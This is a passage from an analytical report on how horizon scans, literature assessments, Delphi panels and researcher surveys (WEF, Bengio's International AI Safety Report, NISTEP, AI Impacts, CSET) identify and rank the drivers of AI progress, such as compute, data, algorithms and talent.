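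The entry on fear of missing out includes evidence that this fear may not drive development for long. If Gartner is right, hype is bringing money into agentic AI now but will lead to many cancelled projects within a couple of years. The ICO also mentions "agent washing", in which sellers relabel older products as agents, so some of the apparent growth in agents may only be a change of name.

### How a scoring system favours what already attracts money

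The World Economic Forum selects ten promising technologies from all fields each year. For its *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2026* (2026), it replaced its usual survey of experts with nominations by large language models.

Three models drew on scientific articles and industry news to nominate technologies in eight academic fields and 13 industries. Their instructions excluded ideas that were still theoretical. Each nomination received a "trendiness" score, based on how often its key concepts appeared in academic articles over ten years. The Forum then cut more than 1,200 nominations to about 80, using this score and its own specialists' advice, and removed everything featured in an earlier edition. Over two months, outside researchers helped cut the 80 to 20.

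The Forum gave each of the 20 two further scores. One, for impact, ran from 1 to 5 and rose with the number of large social and environmental problems the technology might help to solve. The other, for business traction, combined three measures from a commercial database of companies and investments:

traction = 0.45 × funding + 0.30 × density of active companies + 0.25 × recent acceleration

The Forum took the logarithm of the raw figures, so that a few enormous values wouldn't dwarf the rest, and then scaled each measure from 0 to 100. Going from $10 million to $100 million therefore adds as many points as going from $100 million to $1 billion.

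To see how the weights work, suppose funding scores from 0 points for $1 million to 100 for $10 billion, and the number of companies scores from 0 points for one company to 100 for 1,000. Suppose also that the two candidates are a cooling system for data centres, which is already an established business, and a new way of training AI on a tenth of the usual data.

| | Cooling system | Training method |
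|---|---|---|
| Funding | $1 billion: 75 points | $10 million: 25 points |
| Active companies | 100: 67 points | 10: 33 points |
| Recent acceleration | Slow: 20 points | Fastest of all: 100 points |
| Weighted score | 34 + 20 + 5 = 59 | 11 + 10 + 25 = 46 |

The training method scores lower than the cooling system despite having the highest possible mark for acceleration, because that mark adds only 25 points to the total and the cooling system gets more than that from funding alone. Yet if developers are running short of data, the training method could do far more for AI progress, and neither of the Forum's scores would reflect this.

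Algorithms are at a particular disadvantage because researchers often develop them inside large companies or publish them for anyone to use. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, would probably have scored very low on business traction that year because hardly any start-ups could yet have raised money to exploit it.

The list depended on an advisory council's judgment as well as the traction score. Using a modified Delphi procedure, council members submitted anonymous assessments and then voted in two 90-minute meetings in February 2026. They could also vote on "wildcard" nominations, which let them consider overlooked technologies. But someone had to think of those technologies first, because the earlier rounds had already filtered candidates by how much researchers wrote about them. The ban on repeats also means that a technology listed five years ago can't return,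 even if it has since become much more important.

### Why a long list can't be turned into a ranking

These scans and panels cover several drivers that the scenario teams barely considered, such as hype, savings on staff, national AI plans and world models. A scan is meant to be broad, even if a few of the entries turn out not to matter.

A count of mentions shows which factors scientists have in mind, but it doesn't measure how much each one affects the pace of AI. If 150 of 192 scientists named weak governance and only 20 named electricity, it wouldn't follow that better governance would change the pace more than extra power stations would. Like the scenarios, the count doesn't compare two cases that differ in only one input, and adding more contributors doesn't help if none of them can make that comparison.

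### How a literature assessment differs from a scan

In a literature assessment, experts review the published research on a question and report how strong the evidence is and where researchers disagree. Outside reviewers then check the draft. The largest such assessment of AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. More than 30 writers produced it under Yoshua Bengio, and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on a draft. The OECD also interviewed Bengio for its scenarios.

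Bengio and colleagues report conflicting evidence on whether AI coding assistants speed up programming, where a horizon scan could report only that they do. They cite studies in which programmers with an assistant finished certain tasks 20–30% faster, and a trial in which experienced programmers with an assistant took 19% longer on complex work while believing they had become more productive.

This care makes the report slower and less complete. The 2026 edition appeared in February and covers evidence published before December 2025. It also depends on what developers choose to publish, and it criticizes the lack of public information about how companies build the most advanced models. If an unpublished training trick has caused much of the recent progress, a review of the literature will miss it.

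### Causes and limits in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues name compute, algorithms and data as the three drivers of progress at the frontier. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. For algorithmic efficiency, they cite a 2024 study with a best estimate of threefold a year and a plausible range of twofold to sixfold. Like the scenario teams, they also attribute a growing share of recent gains to post-training and extra compute at inference.

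These figures, though they come from a careful review, settle little about the relative size of causes. Fivefold growth in training compute adds 2.3 doublings of effective compute a year, and algorithms add an estimated 1 to 2.6. Compute's share of the total is therefore between 47% and 70%, so either compute or algorithms could be the larger contributor. This calculation leaves out the extra compute used at inference.

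Small differences in the number of years counted also matter when growth is this fast. Bengio and colleagues report forecasts that training compute for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but elsewhere they calculate that it would grow roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold annual growth gives the first figure after three years and the second after five.

They are more definite about which limits could bite before 2030:

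- **Data.** The public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and the largest training sets are approaching that size. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a dataset half as large would reach the limit in about nine months. Of the possible substitutes, images and video carry less meaning for their size, while synthetic data can let errors build up from one generation of models to the next where a computer can't check the answers.
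- **Electricity.** The largest training run in 2030 would need 4–16 gigawatts. Bengio and colleagues think American efforts to expand the power supply and link data centres across regions can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts, so they don't expect energy to halt growth this decade. The top of their own range is well above 10, however.
- **Chips.** A new factory takes three to five years to build. Even so, chip production could probably support a training run with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by 2030, ten times what present growth requires.
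- **Money.** The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost $1–10 billion. If revenue disappoints, companies may cut back sharply.

Bengio and colleagues expect developers to cope with shortages of chips and power until 2030 if investment continues, and they call uncertainty over investment a major reason why AI's future capabilities are hard to predict. They don't rank these limits, but their judgements imply that investment is a stronger candidate than chips for what scenario builders call a critical uncertainty, although compute has contributed much more directly to past progress.

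Using AI to do AI research might speed up AI development. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that, at some point in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Skilled general forecasters put it at 8%.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, published a preliminary assessment in July 2026. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The members broadly agree with the assessment, but none has to endorse every point.

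The panel attributes recent progress to investment in computing power, new methods and specialised training data. It cites indices that show AI capabilities still rising fast. It also describes the same shift towards using more compute at inference, and towards synthetic data and automatic checking as high-quality human-labelled data becomes scarce.

The panel lists computing power, data and engineering talent as what companies need to build frontier models. Including talent is a useful correction, because the scenario teams gave skilled people very little attention. But the panel's evidence is about how few firms and countries hold these inputs, and the panel doesn't estimate how much faster AI would advance with more good engineers.

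The panel also observes that developers increasingly need access to existing frontier models to build the next ones. For example, they can use this access for distillation, which trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it helps followers catch up but can't by itself advance the frontier.

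A frontier model that writes software can also help the leading developers. The panel cites a report that AI developers now use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and notes that some forecasters expect a feedback loop to follow. The share of code is a poor measure of that loop because experiments still take time. Both assessments therefore cite a test of AI research tasks, on which AI agents beat people at tasks of up to two hours but did worse than people at eight-hour tasks. The panel notes that models have improved since, so these results are a minimum.

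The two groups seem to disagree about limits. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI believes a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data is hampering steady progress, whereas Bengio and colleagues expect developers to find enough power until 2030 and several ways around a shortage of text. Some of this difference may be in the wording. A two-year wait for a grid connection hampers a data centre even if the country has enough electricity for the largest training run. Until the panel's full report appears, Bengio and colleagues' account is the better guide to how tight these limits are, because it gives figures that others can check, while the panel mentions the double shortage in a single sentence without figures.

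The two assessments agree closely on causes, but they aren't independent. Bengio chaired one and co-chairs the other, and two of his senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. The panel repeatedly cites the earlier assessment, and both groups use data from Epoch AI and METR, as the scenario teams did.

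## What Delphi panels add

Horizon scanners and assessment panels name many causes of AI progress, but they don't have to weigh one against another. The organisers of a Delphi panel can require experts to do this by having them all rate the same list of factors. Researchers at the American research organisation RAND developed the method in the mid-20th century to forecast technology.

The Delphi method suits the question of what drives AI, but hardly anyone seems to have used it for that. Most published Delphi studies on AI cover its uses, risks or regulation. The closest to a rating of drivers is Japan's national technology survey, in which thousands of researchers said what each technology would need.

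### How a Delphi works

A full Delphi study has six steps:

1. The organisers recruit experts. For Japan's 2019 survey, they planned to approach a core network of about 2,000 experts, some 80 academic societies and other bodies, and about 130,000 researchers in a national database, according to slides from MEXT, the Japanese ministry for education and science.
2. In an open first round, panellists write down whatever they think matters. The organisers merge duplicates into a list.
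3. Panellists rate every item, for example from 1 to 5 for importance.
4. The organisers send back a summary without names. It usually gives the median (the middle rating), the spread, and the reasons offered by people far from the median.
5. Panellists rate the items again and can keep or change their answers.
6. The organisers stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the answers no longer change much, or when agreement reaches a level they set in advance.

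A Delphi panel's stopping rule can decide its result. If the organisers continue until 80% of the panel agrees, they will report a consensus whether the experts have persuaded one another or just got tired. Stopping once the answers are stable is safer, because the panel can then finish while still divided.

### Measuring agreement

Organisers commonly use three measures of agreement:

- The share above a threshold is the percentage of panellists who choose the same part of the scale. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, called agreement high from 80%, medium from 70% and low from 60%.
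- The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the ratings. On a five-point scale, organisers often accept a range of 1 or less as consensus.
- Kendall's W shows how far panellists put the items in the same order. It runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

The formula for Kendall's W is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of panellists and n the number of items. To find S, the organisers add up the ranks each item received, subtract the average total from each item's total, square the differences and add them together.

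Suppose five experts rate the importance of three drivers from 1 to 5:

| Expert | Round 1: compute | Data | Algorithms | Round 2: compute | Data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

If each expert's highest rating counts as rank 1, the first-round ranks add up to 9 for compute, 12 for data and 9 for algorithms. The average is 10, so S = 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and W = 72/600 = 0.12. In the second round, the totals are 6, 15 and 9, so S = 42 and W = 0.84.

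The first round looks very different on the other two measures. Compute and algorithms each received a 4 or a 5 from four of the five experts, which meets the 80% threshold for high agreement. The interquartile range is 1 for all three drivers. The experts already agreed that compute and algorithms were both important, but not on which mattered more. A finding that experts agree compute is important therefore doesn't show that they agree on how it ranks against other drivers.

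W can also rise without anyone changing their mind. If experts B and D leave after the first round, the original rankings of A, C and E give a W of 0.78, almost as high as the persuaded panel's. The remaining experts put algorithms first, whereas the persuaded panel puts compute first. Readers need to know how the people who stayed answered in the first round before treating a higher W as a sign of persuasion.

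### Policy Delphis and the disagreement they look for

In a classic Delphi, the organisers want a single group forecast. That makes sense for a question with a correct answer, such as when a chip of a certain speed will go on sale. Policy questions often have no correct answer, so in 1970 the American researcher Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi, in which organisers try to bring out the full range of opinion and the reasons behind it. They recruit people who are likely to disagree, and ask how desirable or feasible an option is as well as how probable. A split panel is a good result. *The art in policy Delphi practice*, a review of more than a hundred of these exercises, identifies 14 crucial design decisions that organisers have to make.

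This approach could work well for drivers too. Two experts may both rate compute at 4, one because she expects larger models to keep improving and the other because he thinks researchers need chips to test new ideas. An average would hide this difference. In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that structured disagreement matters more than consensus. They say decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theoretical models or values.

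Ojanen and colleagues ran a two-round Policy Delphi on European AI governance in mid-2024. Of the 203 experts they invited, 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire, 19 answered the second, and only 12 answered both. The team wrote new questions for the second round, let newcomers join, and reported the first-round results only in general terms. Because no one re-rated any item, the study can't show whether opinions converged.

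On the first questionnaire, 81% of the panel thought it likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for regulation to keep up. While 86% considered strong global governance by the end of the decade desirable, only 28% considered it likely. The panellists considered well-funded enforcement more important than careful legal definitions for keeping the European Union's AI Act up to date.

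These questions are about consequences and policy, though a couple come close to the causes of progress. The panellists rated five stages of an AI system's life by how much the EU should prioritise them in regulation. Infrastructure and computing power came first with 77 points out of a possible 95, and adoption across society came last with 72. With 19 panellists, a five-point gap is too small to rank the stages with much confidence. Even a wide gap would only have shown where the panel wanted regulation, which is weak evidence of what drives progress, since someone might prioritise chips because they are easier to count than ideas.

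The team also asked whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger models in the next few years, which would slow development directly. Of the respondents, 46% thought this unlikely or very unlikely, 41% were neutral and 9% thought it likely. Ojanen and colleagues report a high consensus because they add together the two most popular neighbouring answers, here "unlikely" and "neutral", which total 82%. That is a generous definition of consensus, since half of that 82% were neutral.

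### Panels on skills, forecasting and risk

*AI Skills for Life and Work* (Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth, 2026), a study for the UK government, examines how AI adoption will change the skills people need. The researchers, from the polling company Ipsos, interviewed 22 experts for an hour each in February 2024, drew up a list of issues and then sent the experts one survey. They call this a Delphi study, but the experts had no chance to revise their ratings.

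The specialists thought public understanding of AI in the UK was low and would improve only if people first acquired basic digital skills. Most expected understanding to be significantly higher in ten years. They also worried that misinformation would erode trust and hold back adoption. Their answers are useful evidence about what might limit adoption in Britain, but not about how much adoption speeds up AI development, because the researchers asked about AI's effects on work and life.

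*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) deals more directly with the pace of AI, though its focus is how to forecast it. The researchers invited 32 experts, most with experience in economics or forecasting, and 15 answered four open questions. The researchers condensed the answers into a list of research questions and methods and sent it back for comment. Twelve of the 15 then scored the items for importance and feasibility, from 1 to 5, in a single round.

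The panel gave its highest importance score, 4.62, to the question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress. It gave 4.1, compared with an average of 3.83, to a question about which indicators are most useful, with compute, talent and investment among the examples. So the panel thought it worth studying how useful each indicator is for forecasting, but it did not rate compute against talent. "Why is progress faster in some metrics than others?", perhaps the closest item on the list to a question about causes, scored only 3.4. Eight or nine people scored each of these items, so the differences are rough. The panel also rated methods, and placed trend extrapolation (4.07) slightly above the Delphi method (3.69).

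*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger Delphi study, with 272 experts from around the world, but it concerns the harms AI may do. In 2025 Alon, Haidar and colleagues reviewed recent Delphi studies on the future of AI in *Futures*. Ojanen and colleagues, who cite this review, describe the existing studies as mostly about particular sectors, such as healthcare, education and manufacturing. Such panels can help a hospital plan for AI, but they tend to take AI's progress as given.

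### What Japan's national survey comes close to measuring

The Japanese government has surveyed experts on the future of science and technology about every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) now runs the survey. For the eleventh edition, committees with 74 members chose 702 topics, which replaced an open first round. According to NISTEP's preliminary Delphi results (2019), 6,697 people answered the first questionnaire, and 5,352 answered the second after seeing the first-round totals.

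For each topic, respondents said how important it was for Japan, when anyone in the world would achieve it, and which policy measures it would need. They could choose any number of measures from a list that included training and securing people, more research funding and better research infrastructure.

In the computing field, respondents ticked training and securing people most often for AI. The share reached 79% for three AI topics. One of these was a theoretical explanation of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. For a supercomputer about 100 times as energy-efficient as those of 2019, 85% ticked more research money. Skilled people are more prominent in these answers than in the British or OECD scenarios.

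Still, this is weaker evidence than a ranking of drivers. Respondents didn't have to choose between people and money, and the list didn't include compute or data, although research infrastructure might cover both. About 69% of respondents in this field worked at academic institutions, which would benefit from more spending on training. The question was also about what Japanese policy should supply, and a country can be short of something that has contributed little to AI progress so far.

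Some of the survey's forecasts can now be checked. In 2019, the median respondent expected AI to generate natural-seeming text, images and sound by 2027, and to hold natural conversations with people by 2028. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in a NISTEP paper on how the surveys have covered AI, describe talking to it as so natural that it feels like talking to a person. By that standard, the median forecast for conversation, from 242 respondents, was at least five years too late, despite the large panel and second round. Respondents who misjudged the pace of AI development by this much may well have misjudged its causes too.

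The twelfth survey covered 836 topics in two rounds in 2024. Only people who had answered the first round could take part in the second (NISTEP call for participants, 2024). More than 4,700 experts took part, according to Koiwai (2026). The five topics they rated most important concerned battery recycling, urban floods, river embankments, protection against hacking, and weather forecasting, none of which is an input to AI.

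Kishimoto and Tomizawa searched the surveys for topics that mention AI and found 6 in the 2015 edition, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. Two of the recent topics resemble drivers of AI development. An AI system that uses quantum computing to cut its power consumption by several orders of magnitude scored 81 for importance, and an AI that can form hypotheses and test them by experiment scored 72. Respondents were rating each technology's importance, which the 2019 survey defined as importance for the society Japan would like to have in 30 years. The scores therefore don't show whether more energy-efficient computing will speed up AI more than AI-assisted research will.

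South Korea also runs a national technology foresight exercise every five years and has relied mainly on the Delphi method. *'AI, Climate, and Demographic Cliff' Approaching Simultaneously*, a May 2026 article in The Asia Business Daily, reported that planners of the seventh exercise had identified five major trends up to 2050. One is AI and digital transformation, so AI appears here as something that changes Korean society, and its own causes are not covered. SPRi, a Korean software policy institute, has combined expert Delphi surveys with an analysis of papers and patents, but used them to identify emerging technologies.

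Park (2022), in *A Exploratory Study on Key Drivers of Science and Technology Public Scenario*, used a two-round Delphi workshop to look for drivers and applied the result to Korean AI policy. The drivers it identified were the influence of policy, the timetable of the scenario, and technological change based on innovation. These may help structure a scenario, but they are much too broad to distinguish compute from data or algorithms as drivers.

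### Anonymity, drop-out and slow rounds

Anonymity is the best reason to use a Delphi panel on this subject. A young researcher can contradict a famous one, and the famous one can change her mind without embarrassment. An employee of an AI company can say that building larger models is no longer worthwhile without annoying his employer. Adding live meetings, as the World Economic Forum did, may weaken this protection. But anonymity also hides conflicts of interest. If half of a panel owns shares in chip companies, readers would want to know that before trusting its rating of compute.

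Drop-out can seriously weaken a small panel. Gruetzemacher and colleagues lost 3 of their 15 experts between rounds, and the European study lost 10 of its 22 participants after the first round. NISTEP lost about 20% of its respondents in 2019 but still had thousands. Drop-out matters most when dissenters leave, which they may do because they are tired of explaining their views.

Delphi studies are also slow. Kishimoto and Tomizawa point out that committees choose the Japanese topics several years before the results appear. Ipsos held its interviews in February 2024, and the government published the study in January 2026. Over roughly the same period, AI's time horizon for software tasks grew from minutes to hours. The main drivers change more slowly, but a panel that closed its open round in early 2024 might not have listed inference compute. Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments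 will be too slow if AI starts to transform society in the late 2020s.

Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, provide some direct evidence on the pressure to converge. They compared answers before and after the second round of an earlier Japanese survey and found that only the predicted dates changed markedly. The median date moved for about a fifth of the topics, typically to two or three years later, and the range of answers narrowed to around five years for about half of the topics. If the second round had the same effect in 2019, it pushed some forecasts about AI further from the truth while making the panel look more certain. If ratings of importance hardly change between rounds, a second round may add little to a ranking of drivers.

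A real-time Delphi has no separate rounds. Panellists log in when they like, see the group's current answers and revise their own until the study closes. This can shorten a study from months to weeks, but the first few people to answer may influence everyone who answers later.

*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used large language models instead of human experts as panellists on the future of generative AI. The researchers wanted to test a method that might one day make complex long-term forecasts possible without access to experts. They don't claim that the models match human experts. Language models don't drop out, and they can finish a round in minutes. But models trained on much the same text will probably repeat the same published opinions about compute and data, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

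A human panel could still add information about drivers that the scenarios and scans lack if its organisers asked conditional questions, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, such as how a forecast would change under a different level of investment. For example, a panel could estimate how long a task AI will be able to complete in 2030 if training compute keeps growing at its present rate, and if it grows half as fast. The answers would still be judgements, but they would compare two futures that differ in only one input.

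## How AI researchers rank the inputs in surveys

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers to estimate how much less progress AI would have made if the field had had only half as much of a given input over the previous decade. The survey is part of a series run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, with earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022.

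### Which input researchers would have missed most

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed people who had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues, offering them $50 or an equivalent donation to take part. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. Most questions went to only a random subset of respondents, so the ranking of inputs is probably based on far fewer than 2,778 answers.

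Respondents considered five inputs to AI progress: researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, work on larger and more available training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. They thought AI progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen only half as much, and least if researcher effort or algorithmic progress had been halved. They believed that all five inputs had contributed substantially.

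AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the previous round, drew 738 responses and reports the full wording of each item and its median answer.

| Input | What respondents had to imagine | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | The cost of computing falls 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Training data | Half as much effort goes into increasing the size and availability of datasets | 50% |
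| Algorithms | Half as much progress, for example because new insights come half as often | 50% |
| Funding | Labs have half the money, for example $10 million a year instead of $20 million | 35% |
| Researchers | Half as many people of the same quality, for example 500 instead of 1,000 | 25% |

Because the inputs overlap, these medians can't be read as shares of progress, and they add up to 220%.

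AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions in the 2022 and 2023 rounds as nearly identical, yet algorithms fell from joint second place in 2022 to one of the bottom two places in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the rounds, which may have convinced researchers that scale mattered more than they had thought. The 2023 round also covered more venues, though Grace and colleagues found similar opinions across venues where they compared them. Alternatively, the lower half of the ranking may be unstable. In the peer-reviewed version of October 2025, published under the same title, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeat that cheaper computing came first but no longer say which inputs came last.

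Respondents' opinions about every input varied widely. Grace and colleagues received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. An answer of 100% for funding would mean that labs with half the money would have made no progress in ten years, which is hard to believe. Some respondents may have entered the share of progress that would remain instead of the share lost.

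A mistake like that makes the inputs look more alike than respondents think they are. Suppose everyone believes that halving one input would reduce progress by 60% and halving another would reduce it by 20%, but a quarter of them mistakenly enter the percentage that would remain. The average answers are then 55% and 35%, so the gap between the inputs shrinks from 40 points to 20.

Grace and colleagues argued in 2024 that the fairly even results counted against the common story that cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress. They left this argument out of the peer-reviewed version. It was weak, because respondents' confusion could have produced much of the evenness. The survey's five items also don't include total compute. Developers have used more compute partly because chips became cheaper and partly because they spent more on chips, and the survey lists these two causes separately.

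The respondents may not be the best judges of the most advanced models. The largest training runs take place in industry, and the share of respondents who worked there was only 61% of the share among non-respondents. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents had worked in their main area of AI for a median of five years, so many had been researchers for only half of the decade they were judging.

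### What "half as much" means

"Half as much" is ambiguous when an input grows exponentially. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year for ten years, a little slower than the measured trend. By the end it is 4¹⁰ times its original size, or about 1,000,000 times. Halving could then mean either of these:

- **Half the final amount.** Compute ends up about 500,000 times its original size. At fourfold annual growth it doubles every six months, so the field is six months behind.
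- **Half the growth exponent.** Compute ends up 4⁵ times its original size, or about 1,000 times. The field is five years behind.

If every doubling of compute brought the same amount of progress, halving the final amount of compute would reduce the decade's progress by 5%, while halving the exponent of its growth would reduce it by 50%. Two researchers who agreed completely about the importance of compute could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of ten.

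Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that, for computing costs, the question means a fall around half as far on a log scale, a form they kept to match the earlier surveys. Respondents had to imagine a 5-fold fall in price (about 2.3 halvings) instead of a 20-fold fall (about 4.3). With two fewer halvings, a fixed budget would buy a quarter as much computing at the end of the period.

The examples for researchers and funding describe half the level of each. If labs spent all their money on chips, half the funding would buy half the computing, so the cut in the hardware question is twice as large on a log scale. The 2022 medians for hardware and funding, 60% and 35%, are roughly in that two-to-one ratio. Hardware may have ranked first partly because respondents had to imagine losing more of it.

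The algorithms item involves a much larger cut still. If insights come half as often, the growth exponent halves. With the threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency that Bengio and colleagues cite, a decade of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 59,000. At half the rate, the factor is only 243. Slower algorithmic progress would therefore have reduced the field's effective compute by a factor of 243, compared with a factor of 4 for more expensive hardware. Anyone who did this calculation would have ranked algorithms far ahead of hardware. Respondents ranked algorithms behind hardware in both rounds, so most were probably giving a general impression of what had mattered.

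The size of the answers supports the same conclusion. If falling hardware prices had caused all of AI's progress, with each halving contributing equally, losing 2 of the 4.3 halvings would have reduced that progress by 46%, but the median respondent in 2022 estimated a 60% reduction. The larger figure is possible, because current methods may only start to work well above a certain amount of compute, and cheap chips may also have attracted people and money to the field. But it would be a mistake to treat the 60% as a measurement in a model of AI progress.

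The data item is even vaguer. AI Impacts suggested that there might have been half as many datasets, or that the existing ones might have been substantially smaller or of lower quality. With half as many datasets, researchers might have neglected some topics entirely, whereas smaller datasets might have led to slightly worse results on the same topics.

These surveys are decent evidence that researchers saw cheaper computing as very important to past progress, but much weaker evidence of how far it was ahead of the other inputs. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group uses almost entirely identical questions every year to track changes in opinion. That is a good reason to keep this wording, but adding a second version that halved every input on a log scale would make the ranking much easier to interpret.

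### What holds back researchers' own projects

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed American AI researchers in 2022 and found that compute was not the main constraint for most of them, and that talent was in some ways more important. CSET warned that compute is not an "all-purpose lever" for governments that hope to speed up AI research at home by providing compute and slow it down abroad by restricting access.

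*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes how CSET surveyed AI researchers. CSET listed 27,172 researchers at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, then added 3,894 people in technical AI jobs found through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who completed the survey, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government.

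Respondents first rated how much different inputs had mattered to their most significant project of the previous five years. Ninety percent called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. Gelles and colleagues then asked what respondents would spend the money on first if their project's budget doubled. About half would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

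Researchers had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. They had revised projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute, but not more often for lack of people. While 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

These answers are hard to interpret partly because researchers choose projects that suit the resources they have. One respondent told CSET that they would love more compute but had picked projects that didn't depend on it, and had several lifetimes' worth of them. Such a researcher would rarely reject a project for lack of compute, even if a thousand times as much would let them do more important work. The survey measures what hinders the research people have chosen, which may differ a lot from the research they would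 choose with more resources.

A second difficulty is that the survey counts every respondent equally. Respondents who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough of it and were more likely to credit it with past and future progress. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute constrains progress towards more general models, but their results suggest that this affects only a small minority of researchers. Equal weighting suits a government that wants to help the whole research community, but most of the rapid progress that foresight teams are trying to explain comes from the minority who build the largest models. If 10 of the 410 respondents had worked on such models, their answers would have made up less than 3% of the average.

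The sample probably included very few frontier AI researchers. Gelles and colleagues asked how many hours of processor time each person's most compute-intensive project had used, and found no meaningful difference between academia and industry. So few people chose the highest option, "more than 500,000" hours, that the team merged it with the one below. At $2 an hour, a training run costing $10 million would use 5 million hours, ten times the threshold for that option. The survey is therefore good evidence about ordinary AI research in the United States but poor evidence about frontier research.

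### Talent as a driver

In the CSET survey, 90% of respondents considered talent very or extremely important to their own best project, but only 32% strongly agreed that having more researchers had driven AI's progress over the past decade. Researcher effort also ranks at or near the bottom of the inputs in the AI Impacts surveys.

These answers are compatible if "talent" means particular skills and "more researchers" means more people. A project may fail without someone who knows how to train a large model. But if the field had half as many people with that skill, they might still have made most of the same discoveries, because many teams work on similar ideas at the same time. The median estimates in the 2022 AI Impacts survey fit this explanation. Respondents thought that half as much algorithmic progress would have reduced AI's advance by 50%, but half as many researchers would have reduced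 it by only 25%. They seem to have assumed that half the researchers would have found well over half of the new algorithms.

The case for talent as a driver is narrower than CSET's headline suggests. A shortage of skilled people can clearly delay individual projects, and companies may compete hard to hire them. But when one company hires an engineer from another, the total supply of talent stays the same. The move speeds up AI only if the engineer achieves more in the new job, perhaps because the new employer has more chips. One person who wrote comments for CSET worried that a similar move from universities to companies would leave a few companies in control of the most advanced AI, a concern more about who benefits from talent than about how much of it there is.

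Immigration, by contrast, could change the total number of people who work in AI. One respondent complained that foreign students do excellent doctoral research in the US and then struggle to continue it after graduating. The field loses their work if they leave AI altogether, but if they continue it abroad, the loss may be only to the US.

Respondents' preferences also complicate the idea that people matter more than compute. When Gelles and colleagues asked which of five kinds of government support would be useful, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 chose compute, 238 chose data and only 148 chose technical staff. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers want flexibility, since they can use a grant for almost anything and compute for any calculation. Respondents may also have doubted that a government could send them the right people. A government can supply chips much more easily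 than rare skills, so providing compute may be the more practical policy even where talent is the tighter constraint.

### Looking back and looking ahead

CSET also asked respondents how much they agreed that each of five factors had driven AI progress in the field as a whole over the past decade, and would drive it over the next. The table gives the share who strongly agreed.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade | Change in points |
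|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% | −19 |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% | −3 |
| Stronger backing for AI work | 33% | 42% | +9 |
| Growth in the number of researchers | 32% | 35% | +3 |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% | +22 |

Looking back on the field's progress, researchers in the CSET survey ranked compute first and algorithms last, much as the AI Impacts respondents did a year later. The two surveys seem to conflict because CSET's headline finding is about researchers' own projects.

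When respondents look ahead, algorithms move from last place to first, and compute drops from first to fourth. Only these two changes were statistically significant. Respondents could strongly agree with all five statements, so the order comes from comparing percentages, not from a forced choice. People might be more cautious about the future in general, which would lower every figure but can't explain the rise for algorithms.

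Most respondents expected compute to play the same role in the next decade as in the last, or a smaller one. The companies that train the largest models have acted as if they expect a larger one. The investment plans that Hobbs and colleagues cite run to hundreds of billions of dollars, and measured training compute has kept growing several-fold a year. This doesn't prove the respondents wrong, because some of the new chips are used to run models for customers instead of training them. The decade also runs until 2032, so a shortage of money or electricity could still reduce compute's role.

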